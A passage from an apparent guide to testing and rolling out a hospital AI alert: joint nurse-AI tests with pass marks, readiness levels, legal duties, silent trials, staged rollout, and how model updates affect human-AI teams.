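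The organisers divide the patients into two sets of 12 that are about equally difficult. Half the nurses have the alert for set A but not for set B, and the others do the reverse. No nurse sees the same patient twice, yet the hospital gets results for every patient with and without the alert. Unlike in the Dutch rail study, half of each group starts with the alert and half without it, so that tiredness and practice affect both conditions equally.

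In each set, the alert is correct for eight patients, four straightforward and four difficult. It misses two who later deteriorate and gives false alarms for two who stay well. The organisers take these errors from the alert's actual output where they can.

They agree on the pass marks before the first session. Otherwise, managers who want to keep the launch date will be tempted to accept whatever the nurses achieved.

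| What the hospital measures | How | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome when the alert is right | Share of patients for whom the nurse takes the correct action | Higher than without the alert |
| Outcome when the alert is wrong | The same, with missed patients and false alarms counted separately | No more than 10 points lower than without the alert |
| Detection | After each set, the nurse marks the outputs she thinks were wrong | At least half the wrong outputs |
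| Time | Minutes from opening the record to calling the doctor | No longer than without the alert |
| Workload | The nurse's own rating, and a count of other tasks left undone | No more undone tasks than without the alert |

Outcome and detection need separate measures because a nurse may call the doctor out of habit, without noticing that the AI's low score was wrong. She would pass on outcome but fail on detection, and the hospital would learn that the good outcome was luck.

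Timing people's work is more reliable than asking them how long it took. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers with AI tools took 19% longer over their tasks but believed they had finished 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire.

A simple average of all the results from this test would be misleading, because one output in three is wrong in the test, compared with perhaps one in 20 on the ward. If nurses behaved as in the earlier calculation, they would score about 72% with the alert in the test and 91.5% at the ward's error rate. The hospital should therefore report the results for right and wrong outputs separately, then combine them using the error rate from a silent trial, in which the alert runs on live data but staff cannot see its output.

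Thirty nurses who each see four wrong outputs make 120 decisions with the alert, and the other half of the design supplies 120 decisions about the same patients without it. That is enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 25%, but not to rule out a small fall. If accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 11 points either way, even if every decision were independent. A measured fall just inside the 10-point limit would therefore be weak evidence that the true fall is within it. The hospital would need about four times as many decisions to halve the uncertainty.

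When the alert fails a pass mark, the hospital looks for the cause before deciding whether to change the screen, the training or the rota. After the change, other nurses take the test with new patients, since the first group would remember the answers.

### How many failure-free runs are enough

Testing whether nurses would notice a rare, unexpected error requires a longer session that resembles ordinary work. A nurse might spend three hours on a simulated shift, with calls, medicines and a handover, while the alert works correctly. Near the end, it gives a low score to one patient who is clearly deteriorating. Each nurse can do this only once, because afterwards she would be looking for an error.

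Suppose 60 nurses take part and all of them find the patient in time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 5%, the chance of 60 independent runs without a failure would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, which is unusual but quite possible. By the *rule of three*, after *n* independent runs with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 60 runs that is 5%, or one nurse in 20.

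If even one of the 60 nurses fails, the upper limit rises from 5% to nearly 8%. Under the rule, the hospital would need about 300 runs without a failure to support a claim that fewer than 1% of nurses would miss the patient, and about 3,000 to support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000. No hospital will run 3,000 three-hour sessions, so hospitals have to rely on other protection against very rare failures, such as routine observation rounds that continue whatever the score.

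The runs must be independent, and repeated runs by the same people are not. If one crew in five always misses a certain failure and the other four never do, the true miss rate across all crews is 20%. If the hospital tests a single crew 60 times, it has an 80% chance of picking a good crew and seeing no misses. With 60 different crews, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 650,000.

Real crews are less extreme, and statisticians estimate how much information repeated runs provide with a formula:

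effective number of runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number per crew, and ρ (rho) measures how alike two runs by the same crew are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If six crews do ten runs each and ρ is 0.3, the 60 runs give about as much information as 16 independent runs. If there are no failures, the true failure rate could then be as high as about 17%, compared with 5% if all 60 runs were independent. The 0.3 is invented, and a hospital would have to estimate its own value from a pilot in which crews sometimes failed.

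The same reasoning applies to patients. If all 60 nurses face the same deteriorating patient, the hospital learns a lot about its nurses but little about other ways the alert can fail. It would learn more by preparing 12 different patients whom the alert misses and giving each one to five nurses. If all five overlook their patient, the test has probably found a weakness in the screen or the training that 60 runs with an easier patient would not have revealed.

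## Deciding whether people are ready

After the practice sessions, the rehearsal and the joint test, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the alert, delay it or narrow its use, for example by leaving out some patients. A single readiness score makes that decision easier to explain to a hospital's board, but it can hide the most important result.

### Nine human readiness levels

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a scale of nine *technology readiness levels* (TRLs), which NASA began developing in the 1970s. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* reports that Judi See, a systems engineer there, heard of a matching scale for human readiness in 2015 and in 2019 formed a working group of more than 30 specialists to develop it. The resulting standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021, rates how ready a technology is for safe and effective use by its intended users.

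A draft of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's standard, *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), pairs each *human readiness level* (HRL) with the TRL of the same number. The table paraphrases both scales.

| Level | Human readiness | Technology readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers describe relevant human abilities and limits | Researchers observe the basic principles |
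| 2 | The team has guidelines for designing around those limits | The team has a practical application in mind |
| 3 | The team knows what users will need from the system | Analysis or experiment supports the critical functions |
| 4 | People try parts of the job with models and mock-ups | Components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | More representative users try prototypes in simulations of parts of the job | Components work in a relevant environment |
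| 6 | The design for human use is mature and works in a realistic simulation or real setting | A prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Representative users test the final design in its operational environment | A prototype works in its operational environment |
| 8 | Representative users test the finished system in real operations, and it wins approval | The finished system passes its tests |
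| 9 | The system succeeds in use, and specialists keep monitoring how people perform with it | The system succeeds in use |

The evidence for levels 1 to 3 consists mostly of documents, such as task analyses, lists of likely errors and records of problems with the present system. Levels 4 to 6 need reports from increasingly realistic tests. Colleagues or students can stand in for users at level 4, but from level 5 the participants must be independent of the design team. Level 6 tests include emergencies and rely more on measured performance than on opinions. The team also tests its procedure for tracking problems, for example by causing errors on purpose and checking whether the reports identify the real cause.

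At levels 7 and 8 the team repeats these evaluations, first with the final design and then with the finished product. The team must resolve any remaining problems with human use before the system goes into service.

The upper levels are hard to apply to a ward alert. A silent trial shows that the software works on live data, but it adds little to human readiness because no nurse uses the output. A joint test on old records is a simulation, so it supports level 6 at most. For level 7, nurses could use the finished alert on the ward with invented patients. Level 8 requires real operations, so the hospital can reach it only by deploying the alert for some real patients.

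### When the technology is ahead

A technology can mature faster than the work on its users. The draft standard treats this as a risk to the whole project and rates it by the size of the gap. Up to TRL 5, the risk is medium if the human level is one behind, high if it is two behind and very high if it is three or more behind. From TRL 7, a gap of one is already a high risk and a gap of two a very high one. (At TRL 6, the draft's text calls a gap of one high, but its chart calls it medium.)

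The ratings become stricter because engineers have usually frozen the design by TRL 7. The draft cites estimates from the 1990s that a change at that stage can cost 60 to 100 times as much. Software may be cheaper to change than an aircraft, but a hospital that has bought an alert can still find it hard to get a new screen. See says that once the design is fixed, "what you're left to do is train the user". Patriot's evaluators likewise left problems with human performance to training.

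Early on, the human level can safely be one or two ahead of the technology level. A team running a Wizard of Oz test may learn a lot about users before anyone has written the software. But the human level can't reach 7 before the technology does, because the tests require working hardware and software.

These risk ratings are based on expert judgement. The working group tried the scale on past cases in tabletop exercises, and an engineer has since applied it to four Army artillery software programs, according to Sandia National Laboratories. The US Congress has also required the Defense Department and the FAA to review the scale. None of this shows that projects using it have fewer accidents.

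### Rating the people instead

The standard explicitly excludes operators' physical and mental readiness. An alert could therefore be rated HRL 8 even if half the night staff on a ward have never seen it.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes five criteria for military AI. One is "Human Readiness Level", the preparedness of operators, commanders and support staff. The others are whether the system does what its commanders intend, whether test results justify confidence in it, whether the organisation can oversee it, and whether its data suit the task.

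An assessor would ask whether operators know the system's limits and whether there are written procedures for using and overriding it. Evidence could come from exercises in which operators used the AI correctly, or from a simulator test they had to pass. Browne and Bailey also suggest training completion rates, but Hawley's observations of a Patriot unit showed that these are much weaker evidence.

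According to the proposal, human readiness may lag behind the other criteria because people need the actual system or a good simulator to train on. The proposal recommends that at least the key staff have training and initial procedures before the first deployment. A low score on one criterion can block deployment. In other cases, commanders might deploy the system with a restriction, such as a ban on using it in certain conditions, or accept a known weakness because the need is urgent.

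The proposal doesn't set pass marks, and Browne and Bailey argue that it is feasible but don't report a trial on a real programme. But it covers something the standard omits, and a hospital needs both ratings. The hospital should give the two ratings different names, because a manager who hears "HRL 7" could reasonably think the nurses are ready.

### What one number hides

*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts the standard to machine learning by giving every level two exit criteria, a technical one for the model and its data and a social one for the people using it. The paper's example is a model that ranks maintenance jobs from records of past failures.

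| Level | Technical criterion | Social criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team has identified the records the model needs | The team has studied the engineers' and managers' tasks |
| 4 | The trained model meets its performance targets | Maintenance staff try ranking jobs with an early prototype |
| 6 | The model works inside the existing work-order system | Staff use it in realistic scenarios, including emergencies |
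| 7 | The model meets its targets on live work orders | Staff test the final system in their real workplace |

Under this rule, an accurate model can't pass a level if the staff can't use it. However, the criteria are sometimes vague. At level 8, for example, the team must have "completed" ongoing monitoring, which never ends. Yalim and Handley acknowledge that many social criteria, such as appropriate trust, have no standard measure. They also say that there is no solid evidence that the method reduces human error, and that it may need to be fundamentally rethought for language models, whose outputs are hard to predict.

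Even with two criteria, a level can hide a serious weakness. In the 2021 draft, specialists choose which of the suggested questions a project must answer. They can also let a project advance with a critical recommendation unmet, as long as everyone has agreed on a plan to resolve it. This flexibility is reasonable for a scale that covers both rifles and office software. But two systems at level 7 may have been assessed on very different questions, and one may still have a critical problem that has been planned for but not fixed.

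Averaging readiness scores can hide a weakness. If a hospital rates five aspects of its preparation at 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, the average is 7. *RAIL* (2026), which proposes a unified readiness scale for AI, discusses a stricter rule that takes the lowest score as the overall one. Under that rule, the hospital would score 3. The board would still need to know which aspect scored 3, because poor data and untrained night staff call for different remedies.

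A level can also go out of date. Yalim and Handley recommend repeating the assessment after every significant update, but admit that what counts as significant is subjective. Performance may drift between assessments without anyone noticing. An earlier scale for machine learning, which *RAIL* draws on, allows for "switchbacks", or planned returns to an earlier level.

Suppose a ward alert has reached HRL 7 and the supplier then retrains the model. The study of the nurses' tasks and the list of who calls whom are still valid, but the joint tests used the old model. The hospital should return the alert to level 5 or 6 until it has repeated enough of the tests to know whether the nurses' performance has changed. It is therefore safer to record a level with the model's version number and the date of each test.

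### What the law requires

Few AI rules require an organisation to prove that a particular person is competent. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient *AI literacy*, meaning a general understanding of AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) explains that they now only have to take measures to support its development, under the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026.

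The duty is still binding, but A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an "obligation of means", so an organisation must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. In practice, it documents its training but doesn't have to certify individuals, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that each country has to set up its authority first.

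The Act has stricter rules for *high-risk* systems. Article 13 requires the supplier to provide instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how people should oversee it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

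Article 26 comes closest to requiring proof of competence. A course attendance list probably wouldn't be enough, but the Act sets no examination or pass mark. A hospital could use results from practice sessions and joint tests as evidence.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A ward alert would usually fall under the later date if it counts as a high-risk medical device. A system already on the market by then comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have their own rule. A supplier could therefore have a legal as well as a commercial reason to describe an update as minor.

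In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers US federal agencies' use of AI. For *high-impact* AI, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety, the Office told agencies to test systems before deployment and make sure that operators had enough training and assessment to interpret the output and act on it. Agencies had a year to comply. The memorandum goes further than the EU's literacy duty because it covers assessment as well as training, but agencies decide what the assessment contains. The memorandum doesn't bind private hospitals.

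The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal covers how to show that an AI system is trustworthy, including how people work with it. Pilots and air traffic controllers must prove their competence under separate licensing rules.

| Rule | What an organisation has to show about its staff | Proof of individual competence? |
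|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | It took measures to support their AI literacy | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26, for high-risk systems | The people overseeing the system are competent, trained and authorised | Competence required, but no set test |
| US memorandum M-25-21, for high-impact AI in federal agencies | Operators have had enough training and assessment | Assessment required, but no set test |
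| US nuclear operator licensing | Each operator has passed a written examination and an operating test | Yes |

A general course on AI could satisfy the literacy duty, so a hospital needs its own, stricter standard for deployment.

### A decision for the ward alert

In this invented example, a hospital wants to switch on its alert for every patient on three wards. It has run the 30-nurse joint test described earlier. Each percentage below is the share of patients for whom nurses took the correct action.

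| Criterion | Limit agreed beforehand | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice test | Every nurse on the rota has passed within the past month | All have passed | Yes |
| Alert is right | Better than without it | 95%, against 81% without | Yes |
| Alert misses a deteriorating patient | At most 10 points worse than without it | 60%, against 80% without | **No** |
| Alert sounds falsely | At most 10 points worse than without it | 75%, against 80% without | Yes |
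| Noticing wrong outputs | At least half | 55% | Yes |
| Time to call the doctor | No longer than without it | 6 minutes, against 7 without | Yes |
| Tasks left undone | No more than without it | 14, against 15 without | Yes |
| Switching off at night | Within 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |

If one output in 20 were wrong, with the errors split evenly between missed patients and false alarms, nurses would be right about 94% of the time with the alert and 81% without it. A board that saw only those averages would probably approve the launch.

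The hospital measured the failed criterion on 60 decisions with the alert and 60 without. The uncertainty is about 16 points either way, so the true fall could be smaller than 10 points, but the hospital keeps to the limit it set before the test. The result for false alarms is equally uncertain. The measured fall was 5 points, but the true fall could be well over 10, so the hospital keeps its routine observation rounds whatever it decides.

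Next, the hospital looks at which patients the nurses got wrong. The alert had missed four patients, and two of them had no blood results from the past 24 hours. For those two, nurses were right in 12 of 30 decisions with the alert and 24 of 30 without it. For the other two, they were right in 24 of 30 either way. Two patients would be little evidence on their own, but the developers had already identified missing blood results as a weakness of the alert.

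Repeating the course is unlikely to be enough, because every nurse had passed a practice test that included such patients and many still accepted the low score. The hospital decides to change what the nurses see on the screen and limit the alert to patients for whom it has recent data. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) takes a similar approach to whole institutions, rating whether an institution is prepared to deploy a particular AI system at a specific scope. An institution could therefore be ready for one use but not for a wider one.

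| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Request | Switch on the alert for all patients on three wards on 1 March |
| Decision | Refuse that request. Allow the alert only for patients with blood results from the past 24 hours, once the retest succeeds |
| Reason | Nurses overlooked too many deteriorating patients whom the alert had missed |
| Patients left out | The screen shows "not enough data" instead of a score, and nurses assess these patients as they do now |
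| Retest | 20 nurses who did not take the first test use the new screen on the ward, with new invented patients and the same limits |
| Safeguards | Observation rounds continue for everyone, and the charge nurse can switch off the alert at any hour |
| Expiry | The decision lapses if the model, the screen or the laboratory's methods change, or if launch slips by more than a month |
| Signatures | The chief nurse and the medical director, neither of whom helped develop the alert |

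The retest is necessary because the new screen might cause a different mistake. Nurses could read "not enough data" as "nothing to worry about", or doctors might order blood tests just to get a score. If the retest fails, the hospital delays the launch. Even if it succeeds, the hospital still needs separate conditions for extending the alert to more patients.

Restricting when the alert is used works here because the software can check the time of the last blood test before it shows a score. Many restrictions are harder to apply. For example, telling nurses not to rely on the alert for patients with unusual illnesses would be useless, because nobody knows on admission which patients those are. If the nurses' mistakes had occurred in cases that staff couldn't recognise in advance, or had followed no pattern, the hospital would have had to delay the launch.

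## Rolling out in stages and retraining after changes

Even if the hospital's retest succeeds, nobody has yet seen a nurse use the alert on real patients during a night shift. A *staged rollout* expands a system's use in steps, with stated conditions for continuing, stopping or returning to an earlier step. For a ward alert, the steps would usually be a silent trial, a small pilot with extra supervision, wider use and routine use. The silent trial doesn't affect patients, so it can run while staff are still training.

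### The silent trial

In a silent trial, staff treat patients as usual without seeing the AI's output, and researchers later compare that output with what happened. This tests the model and its data connections where the hospital will use them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that a hospital can use the trial to choose the alert's threshold and check data security. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also recording how late the predictions arrive, how much data is missing and how often the model meets patients it was not designed for.

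A silent trial in Toronto revealed a failure that earlier tests had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On stored images, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance that it scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Guessing would give 0.50. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients without telling the clinicians its predictions. Its AUROC was 0.50, and at its chosen threshold it labelled all 523 scans as obstructed.

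The team suspected that the patients had changed, since the new patients were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The stored images were JPEGs and the new images were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

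A joint test on stored images would not have found this fault, because those images were already in the format the model expected.

The second trial also shows that the people who will answer the alerts can learn little from an AUROC. The model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but correctly cleared only 54% of the others. Of the 711 scans, 75 showed an obstructed kidney, so the model would have flagged about 366 scans. Only about 73 of those showed an obstruction, so about four out of five warnings would have been false.

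Researchers also need a reliable record of who had the condition. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon and the family. Ward alerts are also hard to assess, because a correct alert looks like a false alarm if nurses treat the patient in time.

A silent trial can't show how people will react to the output, since they don't see it. If the algorithm in the Ohio State experiment had run silently, its predictions would have been just as misleading, but the researchers would have learned nothing about their effect on nurses. The Toronto team surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 who replied supported using AI in their child's care. The team also found that a user could get a prediction in under a minute without training, but neither result shows what a surgeon would do with a wrong prediction.

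The hospital also has to decide what the researchers should do if the silent alert flags a patient whom the ward seems to have overlooked. Warning the nurses spoils that part of the trial, but saying nothing may harm the patient. The researchers could look at results only after patients have left, if a hospital ethics committee agrees. Alternatively, the hospital could let one doctor see the alerts live and intervene in emergencies, and count how often that happens.

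### What published silent trials measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in Nature Health in 2026 by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and her colleagues, looked at trials reported from 2015 to 2025. The team included 75 of the 891 articles they found. The overwhelming majority of the trials reported technical measures such as AUROC and the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians had found in the same patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The reviewers also found relatively little discussion of how people would interact with the system or of involving staff and patients.

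This gap is serious, although the method causes some of it, because researchers can't observe people using output that the trial hides from them. The published trials may also be unusually successful. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", and hospitals have little reason to write papers about models they abandoned.

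McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group developing guidance on such testing. In University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), she says the main benefit for a hospital is that it can test a tool on its own system and data before the tool affects operations at scale. The group wants to widen silent trials into *translational trials*, which would also cover human factors, workflow, law, ethics and cost. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that there are still no formal guidelines, and McCradden wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine.

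The Toronto case supports making some silent testing compulsory, because the fault only showed up when the model ran on new data. Whether to widen the trial is harder to judge. A hospital should interview nurses, map the workflow and run simulations during the silent period. But if all this work is called one trial, a manager could think that the hospital has already tested how staff respond. The nurses still need a joint test and a pilot.

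### Counting the alerts

Suppose a large hospital silently runs an alert on 400 patients a day, 2% of whom have the condition it is meant to detect. The alert flags 75% of the patients who have the condition (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*).

true alerts = 400 × 0.02 × 0.75 = 6

false alerts = 400 × 0.98 × 0.10 ≈ 39

The alert would therefore sound about 45 times a day, and 6 of those would be true. It would also miss 2 patients. At ten minutes per alert, the nurses would need 7.5 hours a day, or 52.5 hours a week. A full-time nurse is available for 30 hours a week, so the hospital would need the equivalent of 1.75 full-time nurses.

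Even with a specificity of 90%, nurses would find nothing wrong after about 87% of the alerts. Trainers should tell them this before launch, because a nurse who expects most alerts to be true may give up on the system in the first week.

The hospital can store the scores and later work out what results other thresholds would have given. The figures below for the low and high thresholds are also invented.

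| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a day | True alerts | Missed patients | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 86 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 14.3 |
| Middle | 75% | 90% | 45 | 6 | 2 | 7.5 |
| High | 50% | 97% | 16 | 4 | 4 | 2.6 |

With the low threshold instead of the middle one, staff find about one more patient a day and spend almost seven more hours responding to alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an early warning helps the patient and what the nurses would otherwise do with the time. Alerts can also cluster at certain times, which the daily total doesn't show. If 20 of the 45 alerts arrive in the two hours after the morning blood results, one nurse can answer only 12 of them in that time.

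The trial has to last long enough to measure sensitivity, which depends only on patients with the condition. After a week, the hospital has seen 56 of these patients, and a sensitivity estimate of 75% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. After 30 days it has seen 240, and the uncertainty is about 5.5 points. If a tenth of those 240 have no recent blood results, the estimate for that group comes from 24 people and could be wrong by 17 points. These calculations assume every patient is new. Repeated scores from patients who stay for several days would add less information.

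### From one ward to routine use

A pilot is the first time nurses use the alert on real patients, and it checks whether staff do on a working ward what they did in the tests. Suppose it starts on one ward of 25 patients, where every nurse has recently passed the practice test. For extra supervision, a nurse who helped test early versions reviews every alert and every deterioration without an alert, and a developer is on call.

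At the rates found in the silent trial, this ward would have about 85 alerts in 30 days, 11 of them true, and the alert would miss about 4 patients. Even if staff handled all 85 alerts well, the rule of three means that their underlying rate of mishandling could still be as high as about 3.5%. The pilot also cannot show whether the alert saves lives. A trial would need about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 4% to 3%, and more if whole wards switch together.

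The supervision itself may also improve the results, so the hospital should withdraw it for the last two weeks and see whether performance holds.

Wider use tests whether the results hold on wards with different patients and less enthusiastic staff, but the hospital can't tell what caused any improvement unless it arranges a fair comparison. In routine use, the hospital gets the full benefit of the alert and watches for decline, but it no longer has wards without the alert for comparison.

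The table gives conditions the hospital could set in advance. The numbers are suggestions for the invented alert. If results fall between the two limits, the hospital would stay at the same stage for longer.

| Stage | Go on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, 30 days | The alert catches at least 70% of patients with the condition, and the rota covers the hours needed to answer it | It catches fewer than 60%, or data stop arriving and nobody notices |
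| Pilot on one ward, 8 weeks | Nurses examine 90% of flagged patients within 15 minutes, including in the last two weeks without extra supervision | Nurses pass over two deteriorating patients who had low scores, or start skipping observation rounds |
| Wider use, a new group of wards each month | Each group meets the pilot's conditions, and all its nurses have passed the practice test within the past month | Nurses on any ward examine fewer than 80% of flagged patients in time for two weeks running |
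| Routine use | A monthly review finds accuracy and response times within the limits | Either falls outside its limit, or somebody changes the model, the screen or a laboratory method without testing the effect |

A single charge nurse should be able to stop the alert, but moving to the next stage should require the same two signatures as the original decision. Otherwise, a project team that is behind schedule can widen the alert's use by default.

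*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer path for AI that predicts patients' risks. After development and a workflow study, a new or high-risk model would go through a pilot trial at one hospital and a randomised trial at several, followed by routine monitoring. A low-risk model that has already done well elsewhere could skip both trials. Hospitals can rarely rely on trials done by others, however. HealthDay (2026) reports a study that found researchers had evaluated clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration.

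Fosset and colleagues also explain why monitoring a model's accuracy is not enough in routine use. The model may stay accurate while nurses gradually stop acting on its alerts, so patients no longer benefit. Successful alerts can also distort the data used for retraining. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient survives, the record shows a high-risk patient who did well. A model retrained on many such records may learn that such patients are at low risk. The hospital should therefore track what nurses do after an alert as well as how patients fare, and developers need to know which patients were treated because of an alert.

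A hospital can sometimes switch off part of an AI system and keep the rest running. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a sepsis model becomes unreliable for patients aged 70 and over, so the alerts switch off automatically for that group while engineers correct the model. This is sensible, but it creates a training problem. If the screen looks the same, nurses may take the lack of alerts as a sign that these patients are not at risk. The screen should show that alerts are off for this group, and somebody should tell every shift.

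Going back to an earlier version also changes the nurses' job, because its old mistakes return and staff hired since the update have never seen them. The hospital therefore needs to keep the old practice cases as well as the old software.

### Two hospitals that computerised their orders

Two children's hospitals compared deaths before and after doctors began entering orders for drugs and tests on a computer, and the results were very different. The software was conventional, not AI.

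The children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced the system throughout the building in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals for specialised care in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. After adjustment for other factors that affect survival, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

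Seattle's results looked better. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues examined 2,533 admissions to a children's intensive care unit in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (2006). Mortality was 4.22% in the 13 months before the system was introduced and 3.46% in the 13 months after, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among children brought from other hospitals, the group most like Pittsburgh's, mortality fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. That difference wasn't significant either, and the group included only 284 children.

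| | Pittsburgh | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | Children arriving from other hospitals | All admissions to one intensive care unit |
| Deaths before | 2.80% | 4.22% |
| Deaths after | 6.57% | 3.46% |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 |

The Seattle hospital introduced its system later, and Del Beccaro and colleagues called the lessons from the earlier hospital's problems essential to their success. They prepared standard sets of orders so that doctors could enter them faster, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and stressed that doctors and nurses should keep talking face to face. Training people to use the screens would not have replaced these measures, which addressed the work around the software.

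The evidence doesn't establish that Pittsburgh's fast, poorly prepared rollout killed children or that Seattle's careful one protected them. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* that Pittsburgh had changed several things at once. Staff could no longer send orders until the child had arrived and been registered. The hospital moved the dispensing of drugs to a central pharmacy, doctors wrote orders further from the nurses, and staff roles changed. Any of these changes could delay treatment for a very sick child, even without a computer system.

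The seasons may also have affected the results, since only the 13-month period covered a whole year. More generally, a before-and-after study can't separate the effects of a new system from those of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as staffing, an outbreak of disease or how sick the patients were. Statistical adjustment helps only with measured differences.

The same software might help one hospital and do nothing for another, so results from elsewhere don't settle whether it will help locally. Stanford Medicine (2010) reported that introducing computerised ordering at Packard Children's Hospital correlated with fewer deaths. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system*, a before-and-after study of critically ill adults, found no benefit. One explanation it offers is that the unit's paper orders were already well organised, so the computer had less to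 improve.

A hospital introducing an AI alert can get better evidence by choosing at random the order in which wards start using it. In any month, the hospital can then compare wards that have the alert with wards that are still waiting, so an outbreak of flu affects both groups. Researchers call this a *stepped-wedge trial*. It takes little extra work if the hospital was going to start the wards one at a time anyway, but nurses who move between wards can make the comparison less reliable. A hospital with six wards is unlikely to learn anything reliable about deaths, though it could learn whether nurses reach deteriorating patients sooner.

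The Pittsburgh result is at least a good reason not to switch on a new system across a whole hospital in six days. If deaths rise after such a launch, the hospital has no wards without the system to compare with and may take months to notice.

### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

A successful rollout prepares people for one version of the system, which the supplier will eventually replace. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them because she doesn't know this.

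In an online game that tested the idea, paid workers decided whether box-like objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the computer work out the correct answer, which earned them nothing.

Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would make nothing on average (0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0). Workers could profit only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

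After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, but its errors changed differently in each of three groups. In the first, Marvin kept failing on the same kind of object, only less often. In the second, it failed on only part of the old category, such as small blue squares. In the third, it began failing on objects it had previously got right. Workers in the third group did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. The compatible update, which introduced no new kinds of error, improved results.

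The payments help explain why the damage can be large. A worker who knew every one of Marvin's original errors would accept 80% of the recommendations, all correct, and earn 3.2 cents per object on average. In the worst case, all the new version's errors fall among the objects she trusts. If she still accepts 80% of the recommendations, 65 of every 100 objects earn her 4 cents each and 15 cost her 16 cents each. Her average falls to 0.2 cents, even though Marvin now makes 15 errors per 100 objects instead of 20.

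The workers' results recovered as they learned the new errors. They got feedback after every object, whereas a nurse may wait days to learn whether a score was right, or never find out. The errors in the game were also unusually easy to learn because they depended on simple visible features such as colour and shape. The game shows that an incompatible update can harm a team, but the size of the loss would differ on a ward.

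Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what worked before with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

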